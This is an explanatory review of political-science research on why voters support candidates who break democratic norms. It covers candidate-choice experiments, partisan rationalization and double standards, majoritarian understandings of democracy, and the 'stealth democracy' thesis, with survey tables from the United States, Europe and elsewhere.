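These results seem to contradict Graham and Svolik's finding that the penalty shrinks when a voter has more to lose by defecting. The difference may arise partly because Graham and Svolik counted choices, and a voter who greatly prefers one candidate can think much less of him and still choose him. In the five-country experiment, respondents used a five-point scale to rate how likely they were to vote for each candidate, so a candidate's rating could fall even if he kept the respondent's vote. However, Frederiksen reports that his findings generally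 hold whether he uses a scale or a forced choice.

The contrast between the candidates was also sharper in his experiment. His democratic candidates explicitly defended democratic principles, for example by promising to keep polling stations open in all areas, while Graham and Svolik's took neutral positions. He thinks pessimistic readings of the earlier research come mainly from comparing effect sizes. If voters care more about party than democracy, an undemocratic candidate from their own party will win, but that does not mean they punished him less.

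The table below uses the European figures to show how large the head start can be. It starts each undemocratic candidate at 50 percent and subtracts the average penalty. The last three columns then add what he gains by belonging to a respondent's favorite party or proposing her favorite policy.

| Country | After the penalty | With her favorite party | With her favorite policy on same-sex couples | With her favorite policy on taxes and education |
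|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 40.0 | 61.5 | 55.8 | 48.2 |
| Poland | 40.8 | 69.9 | 52.0 | 46.6 |
| Serbia | 42.1 | 65.6 | 55.3 | 48.5 |
| Estonia | 42.2 | 65.9 | 60.0 | 50.8 |
| Germany | 42.5 | 65.4 | 55.8 | 50.6 |
| Ukraine | 42.9 | 68.0 | 55.1 | 48.0 |
| Spain | 44.1 | 71.7 | 58.4 | 49.8 |

In every country, an undemocratic candidate could win by belonging to the respondent's party or by sharing her view on the rights of same-sex couples. Avramovska and colleagues conclude that most voters "forgive" undemocratic politicians from their own party. But adding up the effects shows only that belonging to the respondent's party helped a candidate more than the undemocratic act hurt him. A Swede who voted for such a candidate may have disapproved of the act as much as anyone else did.

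Undemocratic candidates can win both among voters who punish them heavily and among those who hardly do. Among Estonians who wanted same-sex couples to be able to marry and adopt, candidates lost 13.3 percentage points for being undemocratic but gained 21.5 for sharing these voters' view, so an undemocratic candidate who agreed with them would win 58.2 percent of their votes. Among Estonians who opposed both rights, the loss was only 5.6 points and the gain was 18.9, so such a candidate would win 63.3 percent. In Poland, the loss among supporters of these rights was 13.0 points and the gain was 11.0, so an undemocratic candidate who agreed with them would narrowly lose. One who agreed with Polish opponents would win 58.5 percent of their votes.

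Tax policy protected candidates much less, but the experiment was a poor test of whether Europeans would trade democratic principles for money, because the tax cut on offer came with a smaller education budget. Northwestern University's *Financial interests trump democracy* (2026) describes an experiment by Erik Nisbet and Chloe Mortenson in which financial interests often outweighed Americans' commitment to democratic norms.

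### Threats from abroad and warnings about democracy

Voters may also punish undemocratic behavior less when they feel threatened by another country. In December 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 2,611 Americans about Thomas Johnson, an invented presidential candidate from the respondent's own party. Johnson either favored using executive orders to get around Congress and restricting media that criticized the government, or was willing to work with Congress and said critical media deserved respect. After some unrelated questions, respondents read about an escalating conflict with Russia over Ukraine or with China over Taiwan, or a short text about peace. They then rated how well Johnson would handle the situation and how likely they were to vote for him.

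Respondents who read about peace strongly preferred the democratic Johnson. Those who read about a conflict still preferred him, but significantly less strongly. The preference disappeared among Republicans and changed least among Democrats. The threat affected Republicans more, but they were not more tolerant of undemocratic behavior in general, since the partisan groups did not differ when they read about peace.

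The researchers' explanation is that undemocratic behavior makes a candidate look dominant, and that people value dominance in a leader during a conflict. In two related experiments with 18,395 candidate ratings, respondents saw undemocratic candidates as 20 points more aggressive, threatening and intimidating than democratic ones, and as 11 to 12 points less warm and less competent. The evidence that voters then favor dominant candidates during a conflict is only correlational.

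Johnson had no opponent, so the experiment is closer to a primary than a general election. This is not reassuring, because in Graham and Svolik's data even strong partisans were willing to reject an undemocratic candidate when his rival was from the same party.

Warning people about the state of democracy has had much less effect. Frederiksen told respondents in ten countries, including Brazil, India, Poland and the United States, that democracy was at risk of breaking down. Many came to see it as more vulnerable, but they punished undemocratic candidates hardly any more than before.

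### More parties and more races

If voters stay with an undemocratic candidate because they dislike the only alternative, a third party between the two should make it easier to leave him. Frederiksen tested this in England in 2022 with 2,100 respondents. In one experiment, some choices were between a Labour and a Conservative candidate, and others also included a Liberal Democrat. In a second, all three parties always stood, and respondents learned from a description of the constituency whether the Liberal Democrat had a real chance of winning.

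Labour and Conservative supporters were no more likely to desert their own party's undemocratic candidate when they had a third option. Those who did desert him often chose the Liberal Democrat instead of the main rival. Because the candidate with the most votes wins in British elections, this could help the undemocratic candidate. Suppose he leads by 54 votes to 46 and six of his voters defect. He loses by 48 to 52 if they all switch to the main rival, but wins if they all switch to the Liberal Democrat, with 48 votes to the main rival's 46 and the Liberal Democrat's 6.

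Adding races to the ballot had a larger effect than adding a party. In a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Huang, Lovett and Helmke varied both the candidates and the number of races in which respondents could vote. The total penalty for violating democratic principles was 11 percent with one race and 17.9 percent with several. The pattern held across different policy platforms and kinds of violation, and data from the 2022 US midterm elections supported it.

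When a ballot has several races, a Republican who rejects her party's undemocratic candidate for governor can still vote for its candidate for the Senate, so she gives up less by defecting. *Ticket splitting to support democracy*, a conference talk on such ballots, also suggests that people may balance their choices morally, so that loyalty in one race makes it easier to vote for the other party in another. If people defect because they give up less, they should be least willing to do so in the race they care about most, such as the one for president.

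Americans often vote for several offices on the same day, so they can reject an undemocratic candidate for one office and still support their party for the others. Experiments with a single race may therefore understate how much they would punish such a candidate. This applies less to a country such as Hungary, where both of a voter's ballots in a general election help to fill the same parliament. A Hungarian who wanted to keep Orbán's party in government could not use either ballot to choose a different prime minister.

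### Reliable averages and the contests that matter

In *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, Scoggins (2022) conducted a meta-analysis of candidate-choice experiments and found that respondents reliably punished undemocratic behavior. But Scoggins argues that this average hides what happens in the contests that matter most, where partisans must choose between an undemocratic candidate from their own party and a democratic one from the other side. The penalty that Graham and Svolik measured likewise fell from 11.7 points on average to 3.5 in realistic contests between the parties.

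Whether an undemocratic candidate wins such a contest depends partly on how many supporters his party has. Just before the 2022 presidential election in the Philippines, Scoggins ran an experiment in which 67 percent of the incumbent side's supporters stayed with its candidate after learning of his undemocratic behavior. If everyone else voted against him, he would get only 37 percent of the vote if the incumbent side's supporters made up 55 percent of the electorate, but almost 54 percent if they made up 80 percent. To win a majority after losing a third of them, he would need them to make up about three-quarters of the electorate.

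Few parties in long-standing democracies are that dominant. Scoggins reanalyzed similar experiments from these countries and found that enough partisans defected to make democratic decline "highly unlikely". That conclusion depends on people defecting as readily in real elections as they do in surveys, and it gives little reassurance about districts where one party is always far ahead.

Frederiksen is less optimistic about older democracies. He compared experts' ratings of governments' undemocratic behavior with public approval of those governments over time in 43 countries. When governments behaved undemocratically, their approval fell in young democracies but not in older ones. He suggests that as a democracy ages, people feel it is safer, remember dictatorship less well and grow more attached to their parties. He measured approval, not votes, and he couldn't test the idea in the most established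 democracies, such as Denmark, because their governments behaved undemocratically too rarely. His findings are compatible with the result from the Philippines, since a very popular leader in a young democracy may lose some voters by behaving undemocratically and still win.

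## The view that voters do not see their own side's acts as undemocratic

Graham and Svolik's model assumes that voters recognize undemocratic acts. Several researchers think many voters never see themselves as trading democratic principles for party or policy, because they don't believe their own side has done anything undemocratic.

Suppose a governor bars hostile newspapers from his press conferences. One of his supporters opposes such bans in general but persuades herself that this one does not harm democracy. Another thinks governors should have this power while his party is in office, and stops thinking so when it loses. A third believes that an elected leader may do what the majority wants, whatever his party. All three can vote for the governor with a clear conscience, but an argument that changed one supporter's mind might not persuade the others.

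### Rationalizing the act

In *Rationalizing Democracy*, Krishnarajan (2022) argues that people want both to get the policies they favor and to see themselves as supporters of democracy. When a politician's behavior brings these into conflict, they avoid the choice by changing their view of whether the behavior was undemocratic.

In October and November 2020, YouGov showed about 3,300 Americans short descriptions of something an unnamed senator had done or proposed. Each description had four versions. These are the ones for a proposal on immigration.

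| | Ordinary version | Undemocratic version |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | Welcome more immigrants | Welcome more immigrants and prohibit vocal anti-immigration activists from protesting in public spaces |
| Right-wing | Reduce the number of immigrants | Reduce the number of immigrants and prohibit vocal pro-immigration activists from protesting in public spaces |

In other undemocratic versions, the senator kept journalists from one side's newspapers out of a press conference, promised a lobby group a veto over immigration laws in return for donations, or wanted a ten-year ban on union or business leaders running for Congress. The descriptions did not give the senator's party, so respondents could take sides only on policy.

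Each respondent read four descriptions and answered the same questions after each. Respondents first said how much they approved of the senator's behavior, so that they could vent before thinking about democracy. They then rated how the behavior affected democracy in the United States, on a five-point scale from "much less democratic" to "much more democratic", and explained their answer. Finally, they said how it affected the feature of democracy they had earlier picked from a list as the most important, such as the freedom to assemble and speak.

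The table gives the share of respondents who considered the senator's behavior very undemocratic.

| Senator's behavior | Left-wing respondents | Right-wing respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, for a policy they opposed | 46% | 48% |
| Undemocratic, for a policy they opposed | 62% | 51% |
| Undemocratic, for a policy they favored | 36% | 27% |

Both sides judged the same violation far more harshly when it served the other side's policy. This is a double standard in how people judge acts, whereas Graham and Svolik measured one in how they vote. On average, respondents towards either end of the political scale rated their own side's violations as at least as democratic as the other side's ordinary politics. Krishnarajan estimates that 66 percent of Americans judge this way. He counts everyone whose policy views are far enough to the left or right for his model to predict that they do, so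 the figure may include people who judged fairly and leave out moderates who didn't.

The bias was larger for the proposals, which broke democratic rules openly, than for smaller violations such as keeping journalists out of a press conference. This suggests that people do not rationalize mostly when the facts are unclear. The written explanations give some idea of how people rationalized. The people Krishnarajan classed as rationalizers wrote more about immigration, taxes and Obamacare, or about the country and its people, while the others wrote more about speech, protest and freedom.

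In February 2021 he repeated the main parts of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies. In most of these countries, more than half of those who agreed with the policy did not acknowledge that the act was undemocratic. This share was lowest in Denmark and Norway and highest in the Czech Republic and India, though he suspects the Indian survey may have been poor. People in less democratic countries generally rationalized more, but the pattern did not hold consistently in Israel.

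### Whether the ratings show what people perceive

The answers about ordinary behavior raise a doubt about this view. Among right-wing respondents, 48 percent considered it very undemocratic for a senator to do something like host a dinner for a pro-immigration group. When the senator also broke democratic rules, the share rose only to 51 percent. The violation should have made more difference if these respondents had been judging how democratic the senator was. Many of them were probably using the question to say that they disliked the policy, which they could do without misperceiving anything. The violation mattered more on the left, where it raised the share from 46 to 62 percent.

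Respondents also had to judge the policy and the violation together. Someone who recognizes that banning protests harms democracy might still choose the middle of the scale because she thinks welcoming immigrants helps it.

The last question in the survey addresses part of this objection. It asked about the feature of democracy that each respondent valued most, such as free assembly, which has little to do with the level of immigration. The bias remained, even when the senator's behavior violated that very feature. This is the study's best evidence that people misjudge acts, although a determined partisan could still have given whichever answer suited his side. Krishnarajan does not know whether people rationalize consciously. If they do, they are not so different from voters who knowingly trade democratic principles for party or policy.

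### A rule that changes with the president

A voter can also understand what an act does but judge it by a different standard depending on who is in power. Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay (2022), in *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat*, call this "democratic hypocrisy". They asked Americans about hypothetical situations in which either party governed, so that the answers would not depend on who was president at the time. Supporters of both parties approved more of measures that weaken democratic norms when their own party governed, though Republicans approved of them more than Democrats did whichever party governed.

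The same researchers, Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits, then studied real changes of president in *It's Not Just Trump* (2024). They used seven surveys from 2006 to 2021, under two Republican and two Democratic presidents. Respondents said whether a president shutting down Congress could sometimes be justified or never could be. On average, supporters of the president's party were 15.8 points more likely to say it could be justified. The gap was much larger under divided government, when the other party controlled at least one chamber of Congress. Their regression implies these shares:

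| Said that shutting down Congress could be justified | President's party | Other party |
|---|---|---|
| President's party controls both chambers | 21.8% | 11.8% |
| Divided government | 35.3% | 8.7% |

A president's supporters were more willing to let him close Congress when it opposed him, which is also when he would gain more from closing it. This looks more like calculation than a failure to see the act as undemocratic, since hardly anyone could mistake closing Congress for normal politics. But only three of the seven surveys took place under divided government, and the question was whether closing Congress could ever be justified. A supporter might have said yes because she trusted her own president to do it only in a real emergency.

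The researchers also ran their own surveys in August 2020, under Donald Trump, and December 2021, under Joe Biden, asking about sixteen violations of democratic norms. Average support for the violations fell by 13.6 points among Republicans from the first survey to the second and rose by 10.6 points among Democrats. Across both surveys, it averaged 34.1 percent among Republicans and 31.1 percent among Democrats. Earlier studies had found Republicans more tolerant of such violations, perhaps partly because a Republican was president at the time.

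Not every answer depended on which party held the presidency. After Trump lost, Republicans became more willing to accept candidates who rejected election results. In both years, Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of changing the size of the Supreme Court. In each case, the group could expect its own party to benefit. Most respondents in both surveys opposed fifteen of the sixteen violations, the exception being governing by executive order.

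"Hypocrisy" may be too harsh a word for some of these people. *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* (Bor and Mazepus, 2026) describes research by Braley and colleagues on the "subversion dilemma", in which people who value democracy support undemocratic acts because they fear that the other party will subvert it. Someone who thinks it right to break democratic rules only to stop a worse attack on democracy has a consistent principle, even though her answers about undemocratic acts will change when the presidency changes hands.

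### A different idea of democracy

Majoritarians believe that winning an election entitles a government to carry out its program, and that judges and other unelected bodies shouldn't block it. A consistent majoritarian would say the same of a government she opposed. *The Majoritarian Threat to Liberal Democracy* (Grossman et al., 2022) argues that such views are common. According to Bor and Mazepus, the paper shows that many voters regard whatever an elected leader does as democratic. In Graham and Svolik's model, δ is the voter's loss from an undemocratic position. It would be close to zero for these voters, because they don't see the position as undemocratic.

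Later studies disagree about how far voters hold a majoritarian view of democracy. Bor and Mazepus report that, in experiments by Titelman and colleagues, British and Spanish participants supported curbs on judges, or more power for the executive, when given a majoritarian justification. Kaftan and Gessler, however, found that Germans and Poles objected more to proposals that weakened liberal safeguards than to proposals that weakened majority rule, which is the opposite of what one would expect from majoritarians.

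Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen (2025), in *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding*, tested whether people's ideas of democracy affect their votes. In the summer of 2021, when Law and Justice governed Poland, 1,979 Poles rated how essential various features were to democracy. The researchers used these ratings to score each person on liberal, majoritarian and authoritarian (putting social order first) understandings of democracy. The same people took part in a candidate-choice experiment whose candidates held views on judges and public media.

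| View | Judges | Public media |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | The parties should agree on them | Should report independently |
| Majoritarian | The government should choose them | Should justify government policy to the public |
| Authoritarian | The ruling party's leader should choose them | Should defend government policy against criticism |

Each respondent rated 24 candidates, enough for the researchers to estimate how much these views mattered to each person as well as to the sample on average.

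Respondents' ideas of democracy affected which candidates they supported. Support for a consistently liberal candidate over a consistently non-liberal one was about 25 points higher among the most liberal respondents than among the least liberal. More liberal respondents were also more willing to abandon a non-liberal candidate from their own party for a liberal one from another. Party preference explained less than 4 percent of the variation in any of the three scores, so these ideas did not simply reflect party loyalty. In a separate survey that questioned people before and after Law and Justice took power in 2015, the party's supporters did not become more majoritarian or authoritarian.

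However, few respondents seemed to want what the non-liberal candidates offered. Even those with the most authoritarian ideas gave consistently authoritarian candidates no more than 40 percent of their votes. Respondents with a majoritarian understanding of democracy showed more support for non-liberal views on judges, but not on public media. Wunsch and colleagues conclude that people with weaker liberal commitments give these matters less weight when they vote.

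A Pole who knows that a candidate wants his party's leader to choose the judges, and does not much mind, has a low δ even though he sees the violation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that voters value liberal democracy unequally than that they misperceive what politicians do. The link is also only a correlation, because researchers cannot randomly assign people an idea of democracy.

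### Knowing the rule and missing the breach

Graham and Svolik's respondents rated the practices in the experiment as undemocratic before they saw any candidates. Krishnarajan's respondents also knew the rules of democracy. Most named something like free elections or civil liberties as its most important feature, and on average respondents rated the undemocratic behavior as less democratic than ordinary behavior.

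These findings are compatible with rationalization, because voters can rate a practice as undemocratic in general and still not see it that way when their own party does it. The advance ratings are harder to reconcile with the idea that most Americans are majoritarians, since respondents rated ignoring judges appointed by the other party as clearly undemocratic.

Graham and Svolik's model can include a voter who sees only part of a violation. If she sees a fraction q of it, her loss is qδ instead of δ. In the earlier example, δ was 0.1, the platforms were at 0.7 and 0.3, and a voter at 0.6 preferred the undemocratic candidate's policies by 0.08. If she sees the whole violation, her loss is 0.1 and she defects. If q is 0.5, her loss is 0.05 and she stays. A voter who sees everything but forgives half of it when her own party is responsible would vote the same way.

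It matters which explanation is right because information that raised q from 0.5 to 1 would make the first of these voters defect but have no effect on the other, who already knows. If the platforms are at 0.9 and 0.1, though, the voter at 0.6 prefers the undemocratic candidate's policies by 0.16 and will stay with him even when she sees the whole violation. So an experiment in which information fails to change votes doesn't prove that people already knew the facts. They may have learned something and decided it was not worth losing the election over.

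In this example, with voters spread evenly and all of them seeing half the violation, the candidate loses 6.25 points when the platforms are close together and 3.125 when they are far apart. Full information doubles both losses, so he loses another 6.25 points in the first case but only about 3 in the second. Informing voters therefore has less effect when the platforms are further apart.

### What happened when people heard that an act was undemocratic

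In early November 2024, just before the presidential election, Bor and Mazepus showed 3,008 Americans a mock news article about a state election law. The law allowed the secretary of state, the official who runs the state's elections, to appoint special commissioners and order new elections wherever there was evidence of wrongdoing. Versions of the article differed only in the party responsible for the law and its justification. In every version, opponents called the law undemocratic and unconstitutional, and a non-partisan organization warned that it would let the governor "usurp control over election results".

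The warnings did not remove the double standard. On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents supported the law 0.10 more when their own party had passed it. Only 56 percent could say afterwards which party had passed the law, and the gap was 0.27 among people who had read the article attentively. Inattention evidently made the bias look smaller than it was, though the most partisan people may also have been the most careful readers.

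The researchers ran a similar experiment with 2,000 Poles, using an article about a government taking control of public broadcasting. This time, people who could not recall the main facts had to read the article again. The gap was 0.20, but the experiment compared each person's favorite party with the one they liked least, which probably widened it.

Some versions of the articles also included an excuse from a spokesperson, who said either that the measure reflected the will of the majority or that the other party threatened democracy. Neither excuse had a measurable effect in the United States. In Poland, they raised support by 0.06 and 0.08 among people whose own party was responsible, and had no effect on anyone else. If partisans were struggling to justify their side's behavior, an excuse should have raised their support more than that, though they may have already thought of their own.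 The American article also said at the outset that the legislature's majority had passed the law, so readers who think majority support justifies a law already had that excuse without the spokesperson.

Because everyone read the criticism, the experiments can't show what effect it had. Bor and Mazepus think the partisan gap might have been wider without the criticism, and they cite work by Hobolt and Osnabrügge in which criticism lowered people's opinion of politicians who violated democratic norms. They say it is still unclear whether calling a policy undemocratic makes people like it less.

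Frederiksen warned people in ten countries about the state of democracy in general, and the warnings hardly changed how they voted. A voter who sees nothing wrong with her own candidate can agree that democracy is in danger and blame the other party. His experiment is therefore a weak test of whether voters would punish a particular act if they recognized it as undemocratic.

Other researchers have tried to correct people's beliefs about their opponents. If voters tolerate violations because they expect worse from the other side, they might tolerate fewer once they learn the other side is less willing to break the rules than they thought. Frederiksen wrote in 2023 that this approach had been fruitful in the United States, but doubted it would work as well in countries with many parties. A year later, Dias and colleagues, including Frederiksen, wrote in the title of an article that correcting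 such misperceptions "is not effective at treating democratic ills".

Experiments with invented politicians may also be a poor guide to how much information can change voters' reactions. The Danish article *Udemokratisk adfærd fra den virkelige verden* ("Undemocratic behavior from the real world", 2026) compares reactions to invented violations with reactions to real ones by real politicians. It uses repeated surveys of the same people in the United States, Hungary, Poland, Brazil, Mexico and India. It concludes that earlier research underestimated both how much people support undemocratic behavior and how far interventions can reduce that support. This mildly supports the view that voters misjudge their own side, because supporters of a real politician have often heard his version of events for years and may have more to learn. But an intervention can also reduce support by changing what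 people value.

### Results that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about how a voter will judge an act and how she will respond to credible information that the act broke democratic rules.

| Voter | View of the act by her own party | View of the same act by the other party | Likely effect of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades knowingly | Undemocratic | Undemocratic | None, because she already knew |
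| Rationalizes | Acceptable | Undemocratic | If she believes it, she judges the act more harshly and may defect |
| Changes the rule | Justified | Unjustified | Little, because she already knows what the act is |
| Is a consistent majoritarian | Democratic | Democratic | Little, unless she changes her mind about what elected leaders may do |

To tell these voters apart, researchers would need to ask the same people to judge a practice in general, judge a particular candidate's use of it, and then vote. Graham and Svolik collected general ratings and votes, while Krishnarajan collected judgments of particular acts but no votes. Researchers should also use a source both sides trust to tell a random half of the respondents that the act broke the rules, since partisans often discount news from the other side.

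Asking people before an election is decided what a president may do would help to identify those whose answer depends on who wins. For the rest, the best test would be a contest between two candidates of the same party with similar policies, one of whom has acted undemocratically, because a voter gives up very little by defecting. If voters judge the act more harshly and abandon the candidate once they are given information about it, they had supported him because they misperceived the act. If they already considered the act undemocratic and still prefer him to an otherwise similar rival, neither misperception nor what they would lose by defecting can explain their loyalty, and they may welcome the advantage the act gives their side.

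## The view that many citizens care about results more than about process

The explanations so far concern voters who care which side wins. But many citizens barely follow politics, and some may let democratic procedures weaken because they would rather not deal with them. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), Hibbing and Theiss-Morse use focus groups from around the country and a 1998 national survey to argue that most Americans do not want to make political decisions or advise those who do, and would rather not know the details.

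The term "stealth democracy" comes from the stealth bomber, which is hard to see on radar although everyone knows it exists. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse think people want democratic procedures to exist but stay out of sight until the rare occasion when they want to complain. Stealth democracy is government that runs without visible conflict or citizen involvement, so long as those in charge are not self-serving.

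That last condition explains why people who dislike politics often demand more say in it. They dislike taking part, but less than they dislike the thought of officials enriching themselves at everyone else's expense. Levine sums up the thesis as a ranking in the blog post *who wants to deliberate*. People would most like trustworthy, disinterested elites to govern. Their second choice is referendums to keep corrupt elites in check, and their last is a system that requires a lot of talk and work from citizens.

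Hibbing and Theiss-Morse found that many Americans had vague views on policy but very clear views on how government should work, which is nearly the opposite of caring about results and not about process. These people want a process that needs no attention from them. They expect results, such as low crime and good schools, but they assume that everyone else wants the same ones.

### The survey questions

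In *The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy*, Theiss-Morse (2002) reports how many people in the 1998 survey agreed with four statements, paraphrased here.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Elected officials should stop talking and act on important problems | 86% |
| Compromise in politics is really selling out one's principles | 60% |
| Government would run better if successful business people made the decisions | Nearly a third |
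| Government would run better if independent, unelected experts made the decisions, instead of politicians or the people | About a third |

Nearly half agreed with at least one of the last two statements. Theiss-Morse thinks this is because people overestimate how much they agree with one another. In the same survey, 80 percent believed that Americans broadly agreed on the country's most important problem, but only 6.5 percent gave the most common answer, crime. People who believe that everyone wants the same things may see governing as a management job and conclude that politicians who argue are bickering or working for special interests.

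Researchers usually combine the answers into an index. Bloeser, Williams and colleagues, in *Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy* (2022), left out the statement about business people and offered four answers to each of the other three, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They scaled the total from 0 to 1. If the four answers are evenly spaced, someone who agrees with all three statements, but not strongly, scores 0.67. In the paper's November 2018 survey of about 1,500 Americans, 23.7 percent held all three views and 5.5 percent held none.

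The four statements don't measure whether respondents want to stay out of politics, or whether they would still want experts in charge if politicians were honest. Someone furious with Congress could agree with all four and still want to take part. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse admit in the chapter *Americans' Desire for Stealth Democracy* that they take "some interpretational liberties" in explaining why people would hand decisions to others. The focus groups support their explanation better than the index does. One participant, Carol, had been to a city council meeting because a class required it, but said she no longer went because it was cold out and *Wheel of Fortune* was on.

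### What these citizens give up, and for what

In a partisan trade, a voter accepts an undemocratic act because it comes with her party or her policies. A stealth democrat gives up her own involvement in politics, and perhaps other people's, with no gain for her party. In return, she spends less time on politics and avoids the arguments.

A stealth democrat should react differently to different acts. In Graham and Svolik's model, a voter who cares little about policy has a low α, so she gives up little by abandoning a candidate. A stealth democrat should therefore be quick to reject a politician who rigs an electoral map to keep his seat, because that is self-serving. But if he cuts short a parliamentary debate, her δ may be close to zero, since she never wanted the debate.

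Some results from candidate-choice experiments fit this view. Europeans were more lenient toward candidates who wanted to pass laws without parliamentary debate than toward undemocratic candidates in general, and Littvay and colleagues found that most Americans did not oppose governing by executive order. Graham and Svolik's respondents were harshest on candidates with a tax conviction, a plainly self-serving offense.

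Other results do not support this view. Poles heavily punished lawmaking without debate, and European non-voters, who presumably include many people with little interest in politics, were lenient towards undemocratic acts in general. These experiments also didn't measure stealth attitudes, so they can't show that the lenient respondents were stealth democrats.

### Whether people would take part in cleaner politics

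Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue that people dislike reaching decisions openly among others who disagree, even in the best circumstances. They anticipate and reject the main objection to the thesis, which is that people stay away from politics because they think it is corrupt, and would come back if it weren't.

In *Who Wants To Deliberate* (2010), Neblo, Esterling and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other. In September 2008 they asked 404 Americans whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved in politics if self-serving officials and powerful special interests had less influence, and then asked the same question about their having more influence. The stealth thesis predicts that people will withdraw when politics becomes cleaner, because they no longer need to keep watch. Only 8 percent answered that way, while 62 percent said they would be more interested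 if politics were cleaner and less interested if it were dirtier. The other 30 percent gave the same answer to both questions. When the researchers asked specifically about discussion sessions with members of Congress, an even smaller share fit the stealth pattern.

However, the questions make one answer much more flattering than the other. People can easily say they would be active citizens if only politicians behaved better, since they don't have to act on it. Both questions also appeared on the same screen, which made the contrast easy to notice.

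Neblo and colleagues also ran a larger survey in 2006, asking people how interested they would be in a session where citizens discuss public issues. They randomly varied the session's length, whether it took place online, whether it had a set topic, whether an official attended and whether participants received $25. Across all versions, 83 percent were at least somewhat interested. People were about as interested in a day-long session as in an hour-long one, which suggests that many had not thought hard about giving up the day.

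In a better test, the researchers sent out real invitations. In the summer and early fall of 2006, they asked people in 13 congressional districts to discuss immigration policy online with their own member of Congress. Participants had to complete four surveys, read background material and be free for an hour at a fixed time. Of those asked, 65 percent agreed in principle. The researchers randomly chose some of these people to attend, and 34 percent of those chosen turned up. At that rate, about 22 percent of the people asked would have taken part if everyone who agreed had been given a place.

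That is a lot for an hour on immigration policy, and far more than one would expect if most people would do almost anything to avoid politics. Still, 78 would not have been there. The people studied all belonged to a survey company's panel and so were used to answering questions, which may have raised the figure. But some of those who agreed to attend and then missed the session may have been busy, since almost nothing the researchers measured predicted who would turn up.

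People with lower incomes were more willing to take part than those with higher incomes, the reverse of the usual pattern in American politics. People with higher scores on the stealth index were also more likely to accept the invitation, once the researchers accounted for other differences, which is harder to reconcile with the thesis. They were no more or less likely than others to turn up.

All four stealth statements are worded so that agreeing raises a person's score, which could inflate the scores of people who agree with whatever they read. To balance the index and check for this, Neblo and colleagues wrote four opposing statements, for example that officials should debate thoroughly before making major changes, and that the people and their representatives should have the final say over unelected experts. If the stealth index measured a settled preference, people who scored high on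 it should have rejected the new statements. But the two sets of answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07, and agreement with the new statements was very high. A habit of agreeing can't explain this, since only 4 percent agreed with all eight statements. Neblo and colleagues came to think that answers to the new statements reflect how people believe democracy should work in principle, while answers to the stealth statements reflect what they would settle for as a step away from corrupt politics. However, thorough debate, like democracy, is easy to approve of in a survey, so the new statements may reveal little about what people would put up with.

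Theiss-Morse describes an experiment that seems to support her side. People who told a self-interested decision-maker what they wanted were more upset by the outcome than people who had no say, presumably because he had heard them and still put himself first. Inviting people to take part in a system they think is rigged could therefore make them angrier. The result doesn't show how people would feel about taking part in a system they trusted, which is the point in dispute.

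### Britain and Finland

Stealth attitudes exist outside the United States too. In *Understanding and Challenging Populist Negativity towards Politics*, Stoker and Hay found them well established in Britain, as earlier researchers had in Finland. Stoker and Hay consider these attitudes populist, and found them linked to people's age, the newspapers they read and their concerns about how politicians govern. The last link fits the idea that the attitudes are partly a complaint about current politics.

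Webb, Bale and Taggart (2010), in *Deliberative Versus Parliamentary Democracy in the UK*, held six discussion groups of eight to twelve people. Some participants were "dissatisfied democrats", who are educated, politically active and want more say. The researchers expected them to benefit from the discussion and stealth democrats to find it discouraging. The stealth democrats showed no sign of enjoying it less and did not come away less confident. However, the groups were small, and the researchers recruited participants by age, education and class, so the "stealth democrats" were people they expected to fit that description.

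Webb's later survey, *Who is willing to participate*, found that dissatisfied democrats were more common than stealth democrats in Britain. Both groups distrusted politicians. The stealth democrats were generally less interested in politics and did not want to participate more, but they liked the idea of direct democracy. In Finland, according to Webb and colleagues, Bengtsson and Mattila found that people with less education and less political knowledge were among the keenest on direct democracy. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's theory can explain this support, because a referendum restrains politicians and requires very little of voters between ballots. The support is harder to reconcile with the idea that such people would happily leave everything to experts.

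### Rule by experts, and the revised thesis

Support for rule by experts depends a good deal on the alternative. The 1998 statement set "independent" experts against "politicians or the people", and about a third of Americans chose the experts. In a December 2025 poll by YouGov (2025), 61 percent of Americans agreed that the people, and not "experts or elites", should make most political decisions, and 63 percent agreed that common sense mattered more than expert analysis in deciding what the government should do. The gap does not necessarily mean that Americans have changed their minds since 1998. The word "independent" suggests someone with nothing to gain, which may also be part of the appeal of replacing politicians with AI, while "elites" suggests the self-serving people stealth democrats want to get rid of. Heinisch and Mazzoleni (2024), in *Challenging Democracy*, write that despite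 extensive research, too little is known about what disenchanted citizens would replace party democracy with.

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse have since become dissatisfied with the questions too. In *Who Do the People Want to Govern* (2021), they and their colleagues write that research on how people want decisions made rests largely on four survey items that are "not up to the task", and they offer more than 50 new ones. They still think people want elites to make the important decisions, but only once those elites deeply understand the problems ordinary people face.

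This version sets a higher standard for the people in charge. An independent expert who has never worried about the rent would satisfy the wish for someone unselfish but wouldn't meet this standard. The new version also brings the thesis a little closer to its critics' view, because officials can hardly learn about ordinary people's problems without hearing from them. The remaining disagreement is about who should make the effort, since Neblo and colleagues think many citizens would willingly come and explain their problems.

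### Quiet government or a fighter

Bloeser and colleagues raise a different doubt, about whether people who want less debate want quiet government at all. They asked respondents how strongly they supported "protective" leaders, who would bend the rules for people like the respondents, attack rivals' reputations or shut down news organizations that undermine American values.

As Hibbing and Theiss-Morse had found, people who felt uneasy when others argued about politics scored higher on the stealth index, but the most uneasy scored only 0.08 higher than the least uneasy. The strongest supporters of protective leaders scored 0.38 higher than the weakest. Among people who opposed such leaders, those who disliked arguments were no more eager than the rest to cut debate short. Bloeser and colleagues conclude that many apparent stealth democrats want someone to settle the argument in their favor.

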